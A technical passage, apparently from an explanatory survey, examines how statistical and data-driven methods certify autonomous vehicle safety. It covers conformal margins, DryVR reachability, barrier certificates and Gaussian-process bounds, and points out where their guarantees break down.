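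The certified clearance was correct in 93.3% to 96.7% of the test drives, against a target of 90%. With a single forecast, Chang and Ahmed had to subtract 1.43 metres from each predicted clearance. When they averaged the worst outcomes from many sampled forecasts, the correction fell to 0.03 metres, and the share of plans with a certified clearance of at least zero rose from 68.7% to 87.3%. Other road users in the recordings could not respond to the new plans, so Chang and Ahmed claim no guarantee for the closed loop.

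### When traffic differs from the recordings

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which data were collected and the conditions in which they are used. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) measures its effect on nearly 50,000 recorded trajectories from nuScenes, another public driving dataset. The paper predicts each road user's path by assuming constant speed and direction. Margins calibrated on straight driving contained only 66.9% of the trajectories in turns, against a target of 90%. Moving from Boston to Singapore made little difference, with 90% of errors below 23.9 metres in one city and below 23.7 metres in the other.

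A shift can also make the margins wider than necessary. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), margins calibrated on road users slower than 5 metres per second contained 99.8% of the faster trajectories, again with a target of 90%. An engineer cannot tell from the calibration data alone whether a new situation will make the margins too narrow or too wide.

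An engineer can allow for a shift away from the recorded driving if she knows how large it can be. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, give a simple version of this calculation. If no event's probability changes by more than 5 percentage points, a margin guaranteed to hold with 90% probability still holds with at least 85% probability. Robust conformal prediction instead widens the margin until the guarantee holds for every distribution within a chosen distance of the original. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies robust methods to planning among other road users. The guarantee then depends on the chosen distance being large enough, which is another assumption about the environment.

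*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) instead adjusts the margins during operation. Adaptive methods widen the margin after a prediction fails and narrow it after successes. They can follow gradual changes, but they guarantee only the average failure rate over time. A car could stay within a 10% average failure rate even if most of its failures came in the few seconds when it was closest to a pedestrian.

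### When the car changes how others behave

The hardest shift to handle is the one the controller itself causes. An engineer records how people behave around one car, calculates a margin, and builds it into a new controller. The new car may drive more cautiously, so pedestrians step out in front of it more often and other drivers merge more closely, but the margin still describes behaviour around the old car. If the engineer collects new data and recalculates the margin, the controller changes again, and people's behaviour may change too.

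Lindemann and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that the car's actions don't affect how others move. They consider the assumption approximately true for a car that drives conservatively, but acknowledge that it can fail when a robot comes too close to a pedestrian. A reactive bound is less vulnerable because it depends on the positions and speeds of both cars. If people still respond to each situation as they did before, the bound may remain valid for a new controller. However, the new controller may often encounter situations that were rare in the recordings, where little data supports the bound.

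Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, propose repeating the calibration until the margin settles. In each round they run the current controller, record how others respond, calculate a new margin, and move the current margin most of the way towards it. They prove that an idealised version of this process converges if the product of two Lipschitz constants is below 1. One limits how much others' behaviour changes with the margin, and the other limits how much the calculated margin changes with that behaviour. If the product is 0.5, each round at least halves the remaining distance to the final distribution of behaviour.

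In simulations of three vehicles that all try to avoid one another, with a target failure rate of 10%, margins from a single calibration failed in 40.4% of predictions. Repeated calibration reduced this to 11.0%, and also retraining the predictor in each round reduced it to 7.1%.

With two vehicles, the single calibration instead made the car so cautious that it sometimes deadlocked. The margins failed in only 0.3% of predictions, although 15% was permitted. The car reached its goal without a collision in 90.5% of runs, compared with about 97% after repeated calibration. Repeated calibration may not converge in practice, however. In the three-vehicle test without retraining, the margins seemed to settle but began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued the process.

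Their guarantee applies only once the margins have settled, so the car has no guarantee during the earlier rounds. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim to keep every round safe. They calculate how far a planned change to the controller could alter other people's movements, and add that distance to the margin before using the new controller. Let r be the margin in use, q the margin calculated from the latest data, and κ a limit on how far other people's trajectories can move for each metre by which the margin changes. If q is smaller than r, the next margin is

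r_new = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

For example, suppose the car starts with a margin of 2 metres, the data indicate that 0.8 metres would be enough, and κ is 0.5. The next margin is (0.8 + 1)/1.5 = 1.2 metres. This reduction of 0.8 metres can change a pedestrian's path by at most 0.4 metres, so the new margin covers the 0.8 metres indicated by the data plus that change. Reducing the margin straight to 0.8 metres would leave no room for the pedestrian's response.

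Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also allow for an unlucky calibration set. With 1,000 trajectories and a target of 90%, the basic formula sets the margin to the 901st smallest error. They use the 939th, which gives 95% confidence that the margin covers at least 90% of new trajectories.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the pedestrian moved away from the car, but the predictor did not account for this reaction. The adjusted margin shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 metres and kept its 90% guarantee throughout. Without the adjustment, recalibration produced a margin that contained almost none of the pedestrian's trajectories in the early rounds, although coverage recovered later. In a second simulation, with six quadcopters, no method caused a collision. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions by themselves, so changes to the controller had little effect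 on them.

The method needs a starting margin that is already safe and a valid value for κ. Both Lipschitz assumptions are doubtful for people. A slight change in the car's speed can determine whether a pedestrian at the kerb crosses or waits, which changes her path by several metres. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the constants from data, but any Lipschitz constant estimated this way may be too low. Each round of their car-and-pedestrian test also used 1,000 runs with the new controller. Those runs are easy to collect in a simulator, but on public roads a manufacturer would have to record new encounters after each change to the controller.

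Mahrous and Di Pietro show that some environments react too strongly for any such method. They study any predictor that people respond to, and let L be the most that the distribution of outcomes can change per unit change in the predictor. If L is 1 or more, any procedure with a finite amount of data must, once the predictor has settled, either miss its target in some of these environments or give a margin so wide that it excludes nothing. If L is below 1, the data required grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so it is 4 times the usual amount at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9. Their experiments include credit scoring but not driving, so they give no value of L for traffic.

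## Computing reachable sets from a simulator that cannot be read

Proofs about braking and following distance describe a car by simple equations such as x′ = v and v′ = a. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017) point out in *DRYVR* that a real vehicle's dynamics have hundreds of parameters. Engineers' models of these dynamics mix simulation code, differential equations, block diagrams and hand-made look-up tables. Engineers usually can't extract clean equations from this mixture, but they can still run it. DryVR, a verification tool from the University of Illinois, computes reachable sets from such runs.

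### Modes and trajectories

DryVR divides the system into a part that engineers can read and a part they can only run. The readable part is a graph of modes, which for a car include cruising, accelerating, braking gently, braking hard and changing lane. The graph lists which mode can follow which, and when. In an emergency-braking example, one sensor system switches the car from cruising to hard braking after 1 to 2 seconds, and another after 2.5 to 3.5 seconds.

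The other part is a black-box simulator for each mode. It takes a starting state and a list of times, and returns the car's state at those times. It must be deterministic, meaning the same starting state always produces the same run.

Separating the decisions from the motion makes it easier to bound the distance between trajectories. Within a single mode, nearby starting states usually lead to nearby trajectories. But two cars in almost the same state can end up far apart if one brakes and the other doesn't, so there is no useful bound on the distance between them.

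The graph also has to describe the other drivers. In the merging scenario, for example, some variants let the other car accelerate or brake. If a real driver does something that the graph doesn't include, the result no longer applies.

### A line above a cloud of points

A discrepancy function limits how far apart two trajectories can drift, given how far apart they started. Let ξ(x, t) be the state that the simulator reaches from x after t seconds in one mode. DryVR searches for constants K and γ such that

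|ξ(x₁, t) − ξ(x₂, t)| ≤ |x₁ − x₂| · K · e^(γt)

for every pair of starting states and every time up to a limit T. The constant γ is the rate of growth, and K allows for an early increase.

If the equations x′ = f(x) are available, an analyst can calculate such a limit. The simplest choice is K = 1 and γ = L, where L is a Lipschitz constant of f, but this is often far too loose. For a car that slows according to v′ = −0.5v, L is 0.5, so the limit allows a speed difference of 1 metre per second to grow to 148 metres per second in ten seconds, when it actually shrinks to 0.007. Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, obtain much tighter limits from the derivatives of f, and in this example would find the true rate of −0.5. Their method bounds the derivatives over a region containing the trajectories, so the result holds for every state in that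 region, including states that nobody simulated.

Without equations, DryVR has to learn K and γ from runs. Dividing the inequality by the starting distance and taking logarithms gives

ln( |ξ(x₁, t) − ξ(x₂, t)| / |x₁ − x₂| ) ≤ γt + ln K.

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope γ and intercept ln K. Each pair of runs gives one point per sampled time, with the time on the horizontal axis and the logarithm from the left-hand side on the vertical axis. Learning a discrepancy function therefore means finding a line with no points above it.

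For example, two runs that start 0.5 metres apart and are 0.8 metres apart after 4 seconds give the point (4, 0.47). With K = 1.2 and γ = 0.1 per second, the line is at 0.58 at 4 seconds, which is above this point.

Many lines lie above any finite set of points, but a high line makes the reachable sets needlessly large. DryVR uses linear programming to find a line that is as low as possible at time T. It can also divide the run into shorter intervals and fit a separate growth rate to each.

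### Why 691 samples, or 920

Fan and colleagues apply the sampling rule for independent tests, k ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ), to the fitted line. With k independent points, they conclude with confidence 1 − δ that less than a fraction ε of all points lie above the line. If a fraction ε or more did, the probability that all k draws missed them would be at most (1 − ε)^k ≤ e^(−εk) ≤ δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the rule requires 691 points.

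However, this argument is valid only for a line chosen before the points are drawn. DryVR fits its line afterwards, so that no sampled point lies above it. Scenario optimisation has a standard formula that allows for this. For a line with two coefficients, the formula gives 99.2% confidence with 691 points, instead of 99.9%. Reaching 99.9% requires 920 points, so the flaw is easy to repair.

### From a run to a tube

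A discrepancy function turns one simulated run into a statement about all the runs that start nearby. The verification procedure works as follows:

1. Cover the permitted starting states with balls. Each ball contains all states within a distance r of its centre.
2. Simulate one run from the centre of each ball.
3. Widen the run at each time t by r·K·e^(γt). If the discrepancy function is correct, the resulting tube contains every run that starts in the ball.
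4. If the tube does not touch the unsafe set, mark the ball as safe. If a stretch of the tube lies entirely inside the unsafe set, report the system as unsafe. Otherwise, replace the ball with smaller ones and repeat.
5. Report the system as safe once every ball is safe.

With K = 1.2 and γ = 0.1 per second, a starting uncertainty of 1 metre grows to 1.2 × e, or about 3.3 metres, after 10 seconds. If the simulated car is then 3 metres from the unsafe set, the tube overlaps that set, although perhaps no run reaches it. The procedure replaces the starting ball with smaller ones of radius 0.5 metres, whose tubes extend only about 1.6 metres on each side after 10 seconds. If the new runs stay 2.5 and 3.5 metres away from the unsafe set, neither tube overlaps it.

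When the car can change mode, DryVR uses the part of the tube within the permitted switching times as the starting set for the next mode. It can split a long switching interval as well as a large ball.

Some results about the graph reduce the work of verification. In the emergency-braking example, a simpler graph lets the car start braking at any time from 0.5 to 4.5 seconds. The simpler graph allows everything that either sensor system can do, so a safety proof for it applies to both systems.

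If every run through the graph ends in a permitted starting state, the same reachable set covers any number of repetitions, so the guarantee is no longer limited to a fixed length of time. Fan and colleagues applied this to an engine controller that switches repeatedly between normal driving and high power. The ratio of air to fuel was between 14.68 and 14.71 at the start of a cycle and between 14.69 and 14.70 at the end. The other variables also ended within their starting ranges.

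### Results on automotive benchmarks

Fan and colleagues learned discrepancy functions for dozens of modes. They tested each function on 1,000 new runs, comparing every pair at every sampled time. Functions learned from more than 10 runs were correct at 96% of the test points, and those learned from more than 20 were correct at over 99.9%.

They then applied the whole procedure to a set of automotive benchmarks on a laptop.

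| Scenario | Result | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Engine control | Safe | 217 |
| Automatic transmission | Safe | 109 |
| Overtaking, larger starting gap | Safe | 208 |
| Overtaking, smaller starting gap | Counterexample | 153 |
| Merging behind another car | Safe | 55 |
| Merging, other starting positions | Counterexample | 39 |
| Overtaking with a third car ahead | Safe | 198 |
| Third car closer | Counterexample | 21 |

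DryVR also runs random simulations before it computes any tubes, and stops if one of them is unsafe. A collision found this way happened in an actual run of the simulator, so unlike a "safe" result, it doesn't depend on the learned function.

In their study of emergency braking, Fan and colleagues also used DryVR to estimate how severe a collision could be. They considered two cars travelling at 30 metres per second, with a gap of 40 to 50 metres and a reaction time of 0.7 to 2.4 seconds for the car behind. They divided these ranges into 170 combinations, and DryVR either found each one safe or calculated an upper limit on the collision speed. For a gap of 40 to 41 metres and a reaction time of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds, the limit was 17.5 metres per second (63 km/h).

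They then weighted each limit by how often drivers keep that gap and have that reaction time. The average over all cases, counting the safe ones as zero, was 2.86 metres per second. This average assumes that gaps and reaction times are independent, which may be wrong if drivers pay more attention when they follow closely.

### Correct at most points is not correct everywhere

By DryVR's soundness theorem, a "safe" result means that no run of the simulator reaches the unsafe set, provided the learned functions are correct for every pair of starting states and at every time. The learning result shows only, with a stated confidence, that a function is correct for most points. The two results together do not prove safety, because a run that leaves its tube could end in a collision.

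At any fixed time t, the factor K·e^(γt) is a Lipschitz constant for the function that takes a starting state to the state at time t. As with other Lipschitz constants, a finite number of runs can show that an estimate is too low but can never show that it is high enough.

The points used for learning are not independent either. Twenty runs form 190 pairs, and with at least 100 sampled times per run, they give at least 19,000 points. This is far more than the required 691 or 920, but they come from only 20 independent starting states. In the emergency-braking study, Fan and colleagues instead apply the sampling rule to the number of starting states. By that count, 20 runs allow an error of up to 23% at 99% confidence, even before correcting for the fitted line.

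The software fault in the earlier braking example, for instance, affected 3% of the permitted starting speeds, so twenty runs from random speeds have a 54% chance of missing it. A test with 1,000 new runs would almost certainly find it, but would probably miss a fault a thousand times narrower.

Engineers can get a valid statistical guarantee by taking one random time from each of 920 separate pairs of runs. This requires 1,840 runs, or about half an hour at one run per second. Alternatively, they can fit the line to 20 runs as before and then test it on 691 new pairs, over the whole length of each run. If no pair breaks the limit at any sampled time, they can be 99.9% confident that at most 1% of pairs would. The original sampling rule applies because the line is fixed before this test.

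The guarantee must also cover every function that DryVR learns. The overtaking graph has 12 vertices, and each needs at least one function. If 12 functions each meet the 1% limit with 99.9% confidence, the confidence that all of them do is at least 98.8%. Splitting the starting set requires more functions and lowers this figure.

A wide safety margin makes errors in the learned function less serious. If the simulated car in the tube example stays 6 metres from the unsafe set for the whole ten seconds, the conclusion is correct even if the true K is 2.2 instead of 1.2. For a complete proof, engineers would still need an upper limit on K and γ from physics or the simulator's code.

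### The simulator and the real car

Even a perfect discrepancy function describes only the simulator. For the driving scenarios, Fan and colleagues used a simple kinematic model from MathWorks, which describes a car's movement but not the forces that cause it. Its equations are easy to write down, so these experiments do not show how well the method works on a detailed vehicle simulator. The engine benchmark is a better test because its dynamics are highly nonlinear.

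If engineers know that the real car always stays within half a metre of the simulated one, they can widen every tube by half a metre. But they would have to establish this limit for all the conditions in which the car will drive, which is also the difficulty with fitting a model to data.

### Neural networks that predict reachable sets

DryVR has to recompute its tubes for every new starting set. *NeuReach* (Sun and Mitra, 2022) trains a neural network to predict the reachable set directly. Given a starting set and a time, the network returns the shape of an ellipsoid centred on a simulated run. Training penalises ellipsoids that leave out simulated states or are too large. It takes several minutes, but the network can then produce a new set for a simulated quadcopter in about 0.3 milliseconds, fast enough to use while a vehicle is moving.

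NeuReach also has a PAC theorem that requires independent samples. By default, it draws 100,000 training samples from only 1,000 trajectories, so they are not independent. Even if they were, the theorem would say little at these settings. It limits the error to the training loss plus a small allowance and the term

(12/α) · L · √(p/N),

where α is a training setting with a default of 0.001, p is the number of network parameters and N is the number of samples. L is a Lipschitz constant for how the containment test changes with the parameters. The default network has more than 4,000 parameters, so this term is over 2,400·L. Unless L is below about 0.0004, the theorem only limits the error to something above 100%.

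On five benchmarks, between 0.1% and 2.5% of the simulated states lay outside NeuReach's sets. DryVR's errors were between 0.2% and 2.1% on the four benchmarks it could handle, but its sets were larger. For the quadcopter, their total volume was over a million, compared with 374 for NeuReach, which had an error of 1.9% on that benchmark. Sun and Mitra ran DryVR with one learned discrepancy function for all starting sets, although it normally learns a new one for each.

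### Scenarios with several vehicles

In DryVR, vehicles change mode within time windows that the user writes down. In *Verse* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), each vehicle instead changes mode according to rules written in Python. A rule might make a car brake whenever another is less than 18 metres ahead. Verse explores every mode change that the rules allow from the states the vehicles can reach.

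In a longer article also called *Verse*, Li, Braught and colleagues (2026) proved that the program's runs correspond exactly to those of the hybrid automaton that Verse builds from it. Users therefore don't have to translate their decision rules into an automaton by hand. The proof also covers sensors with limited errors. If a sensor's reading of another car's position can be off by half a metre, Verse accounts for every reading within that range.

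The motion within each mode can still come from a black-box simulator, with DryVR or NeuReach computing the reachable sets. Both methods are statistical, according to the 2023 paper. Verse's safety result depends on their sets being true over-approximations, so analyzing the decisions exactly doesn't remove the uncertainty about the learned functions.

Verse checked a scenario with seven cars in 90 seconds. Li and colleagues also compared Verse with JuliaReach, which requires equations, on a line of vehicles that brake one after another. Both tools proved that the vehicles always stay at least 1 metre apart, but they differed in speed and precision.

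| Vehicles | Verse: time (s) | Verse: proved gap (m) | JuliaReach: time (s) | JuliaReach: proved gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 11.1 | 78 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 243 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 21.5 | 4.3 | 447 | 12.0 |

The true gap hardly changes as vehicles are added. The gap Verse can prove shrinks because Verse represents reachable sets as boxes, which do not record how one variable depends on another. Uncertainty about when one vehicle brakes therefore carries over to the next and accumulates along the line. Each additional vehicle reduced the proved gap by about 3.4 metres. If this continued, Verse could prove a gap of only 0.8 metres for five vehicles, less than the required 1 metre.

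Li and colleagues also measured the effect of a sudden jump in a simulator. They simulated a controller that corrects an object's position 100 times a second. With smooth control, the final reachable set was 1.2 times the size of the starting set. When they rounded the control signal to steps of 0.05, the ratio rose to 3.5, because two nearly identical states could now receive different signals. Treating every correction as a separate mode change produced ratios above 100.

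Verse cannot represent vehicles whose motions depend continuously on one another, such as a car whose cruise control constantly adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. Verse's sensor model also doesn't capture how the errors of learned perception systems vary with light and weather.

### Other ways to use samples

*A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2022) estimates the reachable set without fitting a discrepancy function. The algorithm simulates from sampled inputs, takes the smallest convex shape that contains the outcomes and adds a margin on every side. The paper also derives how accurate the result is for a finite number of samples. To be sure that the enlarged shape contains every possible outcome, an engineer still needs to know how much outcomes can vary between samples.

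Other researchers treat the complete driving software as the black box. *QuantiVA: Quantitative Verification of Autonomous Driving* describes tests of Interfuser, an automated driving system, in simulated traffic. The method fits a simpler model to the results and proves properties of that model. These properties hold for the original system with a probabilistic guarantee. The method divides each scenario into safe regions with different levels of guarantee and unsafe regions with confirmed counterexamples. It certified five scenarios as safe.

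With equations, engineers can check a learned reachable set much more thoroughly. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to represent the reachable set, then use an automated solver to check that its error stays within a limit over the whole region of interest. If the solver finds a state where the error is too large, they train the network further on that state. The solver can cover every state because it has an equation to check the network against, whereas a black-box simulator gives results only for the states someone runs. One alternative is to fit equations to the simulator's behaviour and compute reachable sets for those equations. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) does this with neural models of robots, for systems with up to 72 dimensions.

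## Safety certificates computed from sampled transitions

DryVR runs a simulator from chosen states and widens each run into a tube. Other methods start from recorded transitions, each of which pairs a state with the state one time step later. They use these pairs, rather than predicted runs, to compute a function whose values rule out any path from a permitted starting state to an unsafe one, or a set that contains every possible next state.

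### How a barrier certificate works

Let f(x) be the state one step after x. A barrier certificate is a function B, with a level η, for which

- B(x) ≤ η for every permitted starting state x;
- B(x) > η for every unsafe state x;
- B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) for every state x.

In every run, B starts at η or below and never rises, so the run cannot reach an unsafe state. This holds for runs of any length and doesn't require computing which states the system reaches.

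For example, let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, positive to the right and negative to the left. The steering halves this distance in every step, so f(x) = 0.5x. The car starts within 0.5 metres of the centre and is unsafe 0.9 metres or more from it. Take B(x) = x² and η = 0.25. Then B is at most 0.25 at the start and at least 0.81 in the unsafe states, and B(f(x)) = 0.25x² is never larger than B(x) = x². B therefore never rises above η, and the car never reaches an unsafe state.

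Finding B is the difficult part. Engineers usually fix its form, such as a polynomial of a certain degree, and let a computer search for the coefficients. If the search fails, they cannot conclude anything about safety, as Samari and colleagues point out. A less strict variant makes a suitable B easier to find by letting it rise a little in single steps, as long as it is no higher after any k consecutive steps than it was before them.

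If gusts of wind also push the car about at random, B can rise in an unlucky step, so the third condition has to restrict the average instead. B must now be non-negative everywhere, at least 1 in every unsafe state and at most η at the start. In each step, its average may rise by at most c. Then

P(safe for T steps) ≥ 1 − (η + cT).

We can show this by freezing each run when it first becomes unsafe. After T steps, the average of B over all runs is at most η + cT. B is at least 1 for every frozen run, so the share of frozen runs is at most η + cT.

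The bound can be very loose. Suppose the gusts have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. With B(x) = x²/0.81, η is 0.309 and c is 0.0123, so the car has at least a 50.6% probability of staying safe for 15 steps. The true probability is above 99.9%, because only a gust of more than 0.45 metres could push the car from a safe state to an unsafe one.

### Replacing the dynamics with samples

The first two conditions do not involve f, so an engineer can check them without knowing the dynamics. For the third, she has only the recorded transitions, so she can require B(xᵢ⁺) ≤ B(xᵢ) for each recorded transition from xᵢ to xᵢ⁺. When B is a weighted sum of fixed functions, each transition gives a linear inequality for the weights, and linear programming can solve thousands of these at once. This is a form of scenario optimisation, which replaces a condition on infinitely many cases with the same condition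 on a random sample of them.

Suppose the samples are independent and the optimiser chooses m unknown coefficients. With confidence 1 − δ, the fitted function violates the condition in at most a fraction ε of all cases if

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m).

For 10 coefficients, a violation rate of at most 1% and a one-in-a-million risk of an unlucky sample, ln(1/δ) is 13.8155 and the rule gives 200 × (10 + 13.8155) = 4,763.1, which rounds up to 4,764 transitions. For 20 coefficients, it gives 6,764. The rule is a convenient simplification of an exact binomial formula, which requires only about 3,260 transitions in the first case.

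### How rare violations can break the proof

A barrier certificate B proves a system safe because its value never rises during a run. If B may rise in 1% of states, a run can pass through one of those states and become unsafe, and some runs are certain to do so.

Suppose a software fault throws the car out of its lane whenever it is within a tenth of a millimetre of the centre. The fault affects 0.01% of the positions between −1 and 1 metre, so 4,764 random samples have a 62% chance of missing it. If they do, B(x) = x² satisfies every sampled inequality. But the steering halves the car's distance from the centre at each step, so every run that starts within half a metre of the centre reaches the faulty region within 13 steps and leaves the lane, even though B satisfies the third condition in 99.99% of states.

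A known Lipschitz constant rules out such a fault. In the example without the fault, one step changes B by −0.75x², whose slope is at most 1.5 between −1 and 1 metre. An engineer who knows this limit can space her samples evenly, s metres apart, so that no state is more than s/2 from a sample. The change in B at any state is then at most 0.75s higher than at the nearest sample. At the centre, B cannot fall any further, so she has to allow for a rise of up to 0.75s in each step. The total rise must stay below 0.56, the difference between 0.25 and 0.81. She therefore needs 268 samples for 100 steps and 2,679 for 1,000 steps.

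With six variables instead of one, the same spacing would take 268⁶ samples, or about 370 trillion.

### Guarantees for a single step

Wu and colleagues, who consider guarantees over many steps generally infeasible without such a constant, certify only the next step. Their certificate h is non-negative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In each step it must keep at least a fixed fraction of its value, so it may approach zero but never fall below it. They fit h to sampled transitions and obtain this guarantee:

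With confidence 1 − δ, for at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of all safe states, the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − α₂.

The scenario rule gives the number of samples, with α₁α₂ in place of ε and one extra unknown that measures how far the inequalities fall short. With α₁ and α₂ both at 5% and δ at one in a million, a system with two variables needs 15,053 transitions. The largest test system has seven variables and needs 114,253 transitions, and the computation took 2.5 seconds.

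The number of samples depends indirectly on the number of state variables, although Wu and colleagues write that it does not. Their formula contains only the number of coefficients, but their polynomials have at least 2ⁿ coefficients for n variables, or at least 128 for the seven-variable system.

They also tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA. In the easier test, a standard controller had to keep a car's speed between 20 and 60 km/h, and all three variants of the method certified it. In the harder test, a car with a learned controller had to stay 5 to 15 metres behind another car, whose speed varied at random between 45 and 75 km/h, and keep the speed difference to at most 20 km/h. The two variants that require the inequality to hold for every sampled disturbance failed, one of them even with α₁ and α₂ at 50%. The third variant, which restricts only the average over disturbances,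 gave a one-step safety probability of at least 84%, averaged over the safe set. At 84% per step, a car would leave the safe set within four steps about half the time.

Wu and colleagues suggest reapplying the one-step guarantee at every step while the system runs. This doesn't lower the confidence, because the engineer fits the certificate only once. As long as the system is in the safe set, she can say at any moment that, from most safe states, the next step is likely to be safe.

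She cannot turn this into a guarantee for a whole trip. Even if the car only ever visits states covered by the guarantee, a 95% chance of safety per step guarantees only a 36% chance of 20 safe steps in a row. A 99% chance of 1,000 safe steps would require a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step. With α₁ still at 5%, certifying that rate takes about 75 million sampled transitions for a system with two variables.

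The car may also leave the states covered by the guarantee. The fraction 1 − α₁ is a share of the safe set's volume and does not account for how much time the car spends in each part of the set. In the faulty-steering example, every run heads straight for the uncovered states. Wu and colleagues defend measuring by volume on the grounds that a state's safety does not depend on how often the system visits it. That is true, but the passengers' risk does depend on how often the car visits dangerous states. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee safety for every trajectory.

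### LUCID

Casablanca, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *LUCID*, do aim for guarantees over several steps. Their tool needs the average value of B one step after x, and it estimates this directly from the recorded transitions:

average of B after x ≈ w₁(x)·B(x₁⁺) + … + w_N(x)·B(x_N⁺).

The weights come from a kernel, a formula that measures how similar two states are. To estimate what happens to a car 0.40 metres from the centre of its lane, LUCID relies mostly on transitions that started at distances such as 0.38 or 0.41 metres. The technique is called conditional mean embedding because it represents the distribution of the next state as a point in a space of functions.

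The estimate contains errors, so LUCID can surround it with an ambiguity set of all distributions whose points lie within a chosen radius of the estimated point. The certificate must then hold for the worst distribution in this set. In practice, LUCID adds to c a safety allowance that grows with the radius. An allowance of 0.01 lowers a guarantee over 15 steps by up to 15 percentage points.

LUCID builds B from a few sine and cosine waves. Such a function cannot change much between neighbouring points, so LUCID only needs to check the conditions on a fine grid with a small margin. This step needs no Lipschitz constant for the real system, because B and the estimate are both known formulas.

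Casablanca and colleagues tested the tool on four systems, with 1,000 transitions each.

| System | Variables | Steps | Certified probability of safety | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 15 | 93.07% | 1 second |
| First nonlinear system | 2 | 5 | 63.17% | 4 min 38 s |
| Second nonlinear system | 2 | 5 | 51.63% | 3 min 20 s |
| Overtaking | 3 | 5 | 53.66% | 93 min 56 s |

The linear system is the lane example with random noise. In the overtaking test, a neural network steers a car at constant speed past a fixed rectangle that represents the other vehicle. Simulations from selected starting states gave an estimated probability of safety of about 95% to 100% in these tests, so the certified values are conservative for the harder systems. The certified values also depend on the tool's settings, and for the linear system they ranged from 75% to 93% across the ten reported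 combinations.

However, Casablanca and colleagues certified these benchmarks only for the estimated distribution, without an ambiguity set around it. If the estimate is too optimistic somewhere, the true probability could be lower than the certified one. For the linear system, they used the known equation to confirm that the certificate is valid, which is impossible for a real black box. An ambiguity set with a large enough radius would extend the guarantee to the true system, but neither the required radius nor a Lipschitz constant can be determined from the transitions alone.

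### All the models that fit the data

If the noise has a known limit, an engineer can avoid using probability by proving safety for every model that could have produced the data.

Suppose she knows that the lane example has the form x⁺ = a·x + w, where the noise w is never larger than 0.1 metres in either direction, but she does not know a. The true value is 0.5. She records two transitions:

1. The car moves from 1.0 to 0.55 metres. Without noise, it would have ended between 0.45 and 0.65, so a is between 0.45 and 0.65.
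2. The car moves from 0.8 to 0.36 metres. Here a·0.8 is between 0.26 and 0.46, so a is between 0.325 and 0.575.

Both transitions together leave only values from 0.45 to 0.575. With several state variables, a becomes a matrix, and the exact set of remaining matrices is harder to handle. Amr Alanwar and co-workers therefore enclose it in a matrix zonotope, which consists of a central matrix plus any multiples, between −1 and 1, of certain other matrices. They calculate it by fitting the model with least squares and letting every noise term take any permitted value. In the example, this gives

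a = (1.0·0.55 + 0.8·0.36)/(1.0² + 0.8²) ± 0.1·(1.0 + 0.8)/(1.0² + 0.8²) = 0.51 ± 0.11.

The resulting interval, 0.40 to 0.62, over-approximates the exact one but is good enough for a proof. If the car is within 0.5 metres of the centre, its next position is at most 0.62·0.5 + 0.1 = 0.41 metres from the centre, so it stays within 0.5 metres forever. The proof needs no confidence level, and both transitions can come from ordinary driving.

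The proof depends on the noise limit and the linear form, and an error in either can go unnoticed. If a gust of 0.15 metres had hit the car during the second transition, the car would have ended at 0.55 metres instead of 0.36. The two transitions would then leave values of a from 0.5625 to 0.65. The true value is outside this interval, but the data would not reveal the error. A gust of 0.3 metres would have left no possible value of a, which would at least have shown that an assumption was wrong.

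*Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (Zhang, Niazi and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to more complicated shapes. Earlier versions used convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. If a car may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, a convex set that contains both paths also contains the obstacle, so the proof fails. Earlier versions also approximated the result of multiplying a set of models by a set of states, and the approximation errors accumulated over time.

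Zhang and colleagues describe both sets with polynomials, so the multiplication adds no error. When new data arrive, they keep only the models that fit both the old and new data. They tested the method on a linear system with five variables and a polynomial system with two, and obtained tighter sets than the earlier method. The tighter sets take longer to compute, 2.0 seconds instead of 0.004 in a polynomial test. They use "exact" to describe only the operations on sets. The result still covers every model that fits the data, so it is usually larger than the true reachable set.

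### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from samples and attaches a standard deviation σ(x) to each prediction μ(x). Engineers can use it to learn f and then compute reachable sets. For measurements without noise, the standard error bound is

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ R·σ(x),

where R is an upper limit on the function's RKHS norm, the measure of smoothness that finite data generally underestimate. Noisy measurements add further terms and make the bound hold only with a stated probability.

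Once the engineer has fixed the kernel, σ(x) depends only on where she took her samples, not on what she observed there. It is small near a sample and larger in the gaps between samples, and a fault in the car hidden in one of those gaps would not change it. Only R can account for such a fault, and the engineer cannot observe R.

The choice of R can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose the predicted next position in the lane example is at most 0.25 metres from the centre and σ is at most 0.02 metres. With R = 10, the true next position is at most 0.45 metres from the centre, so a car that starts within 0.5 metres stays there. With R = 20, the limit is 0.65 metres, so this proof fails.

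### Koopman functions

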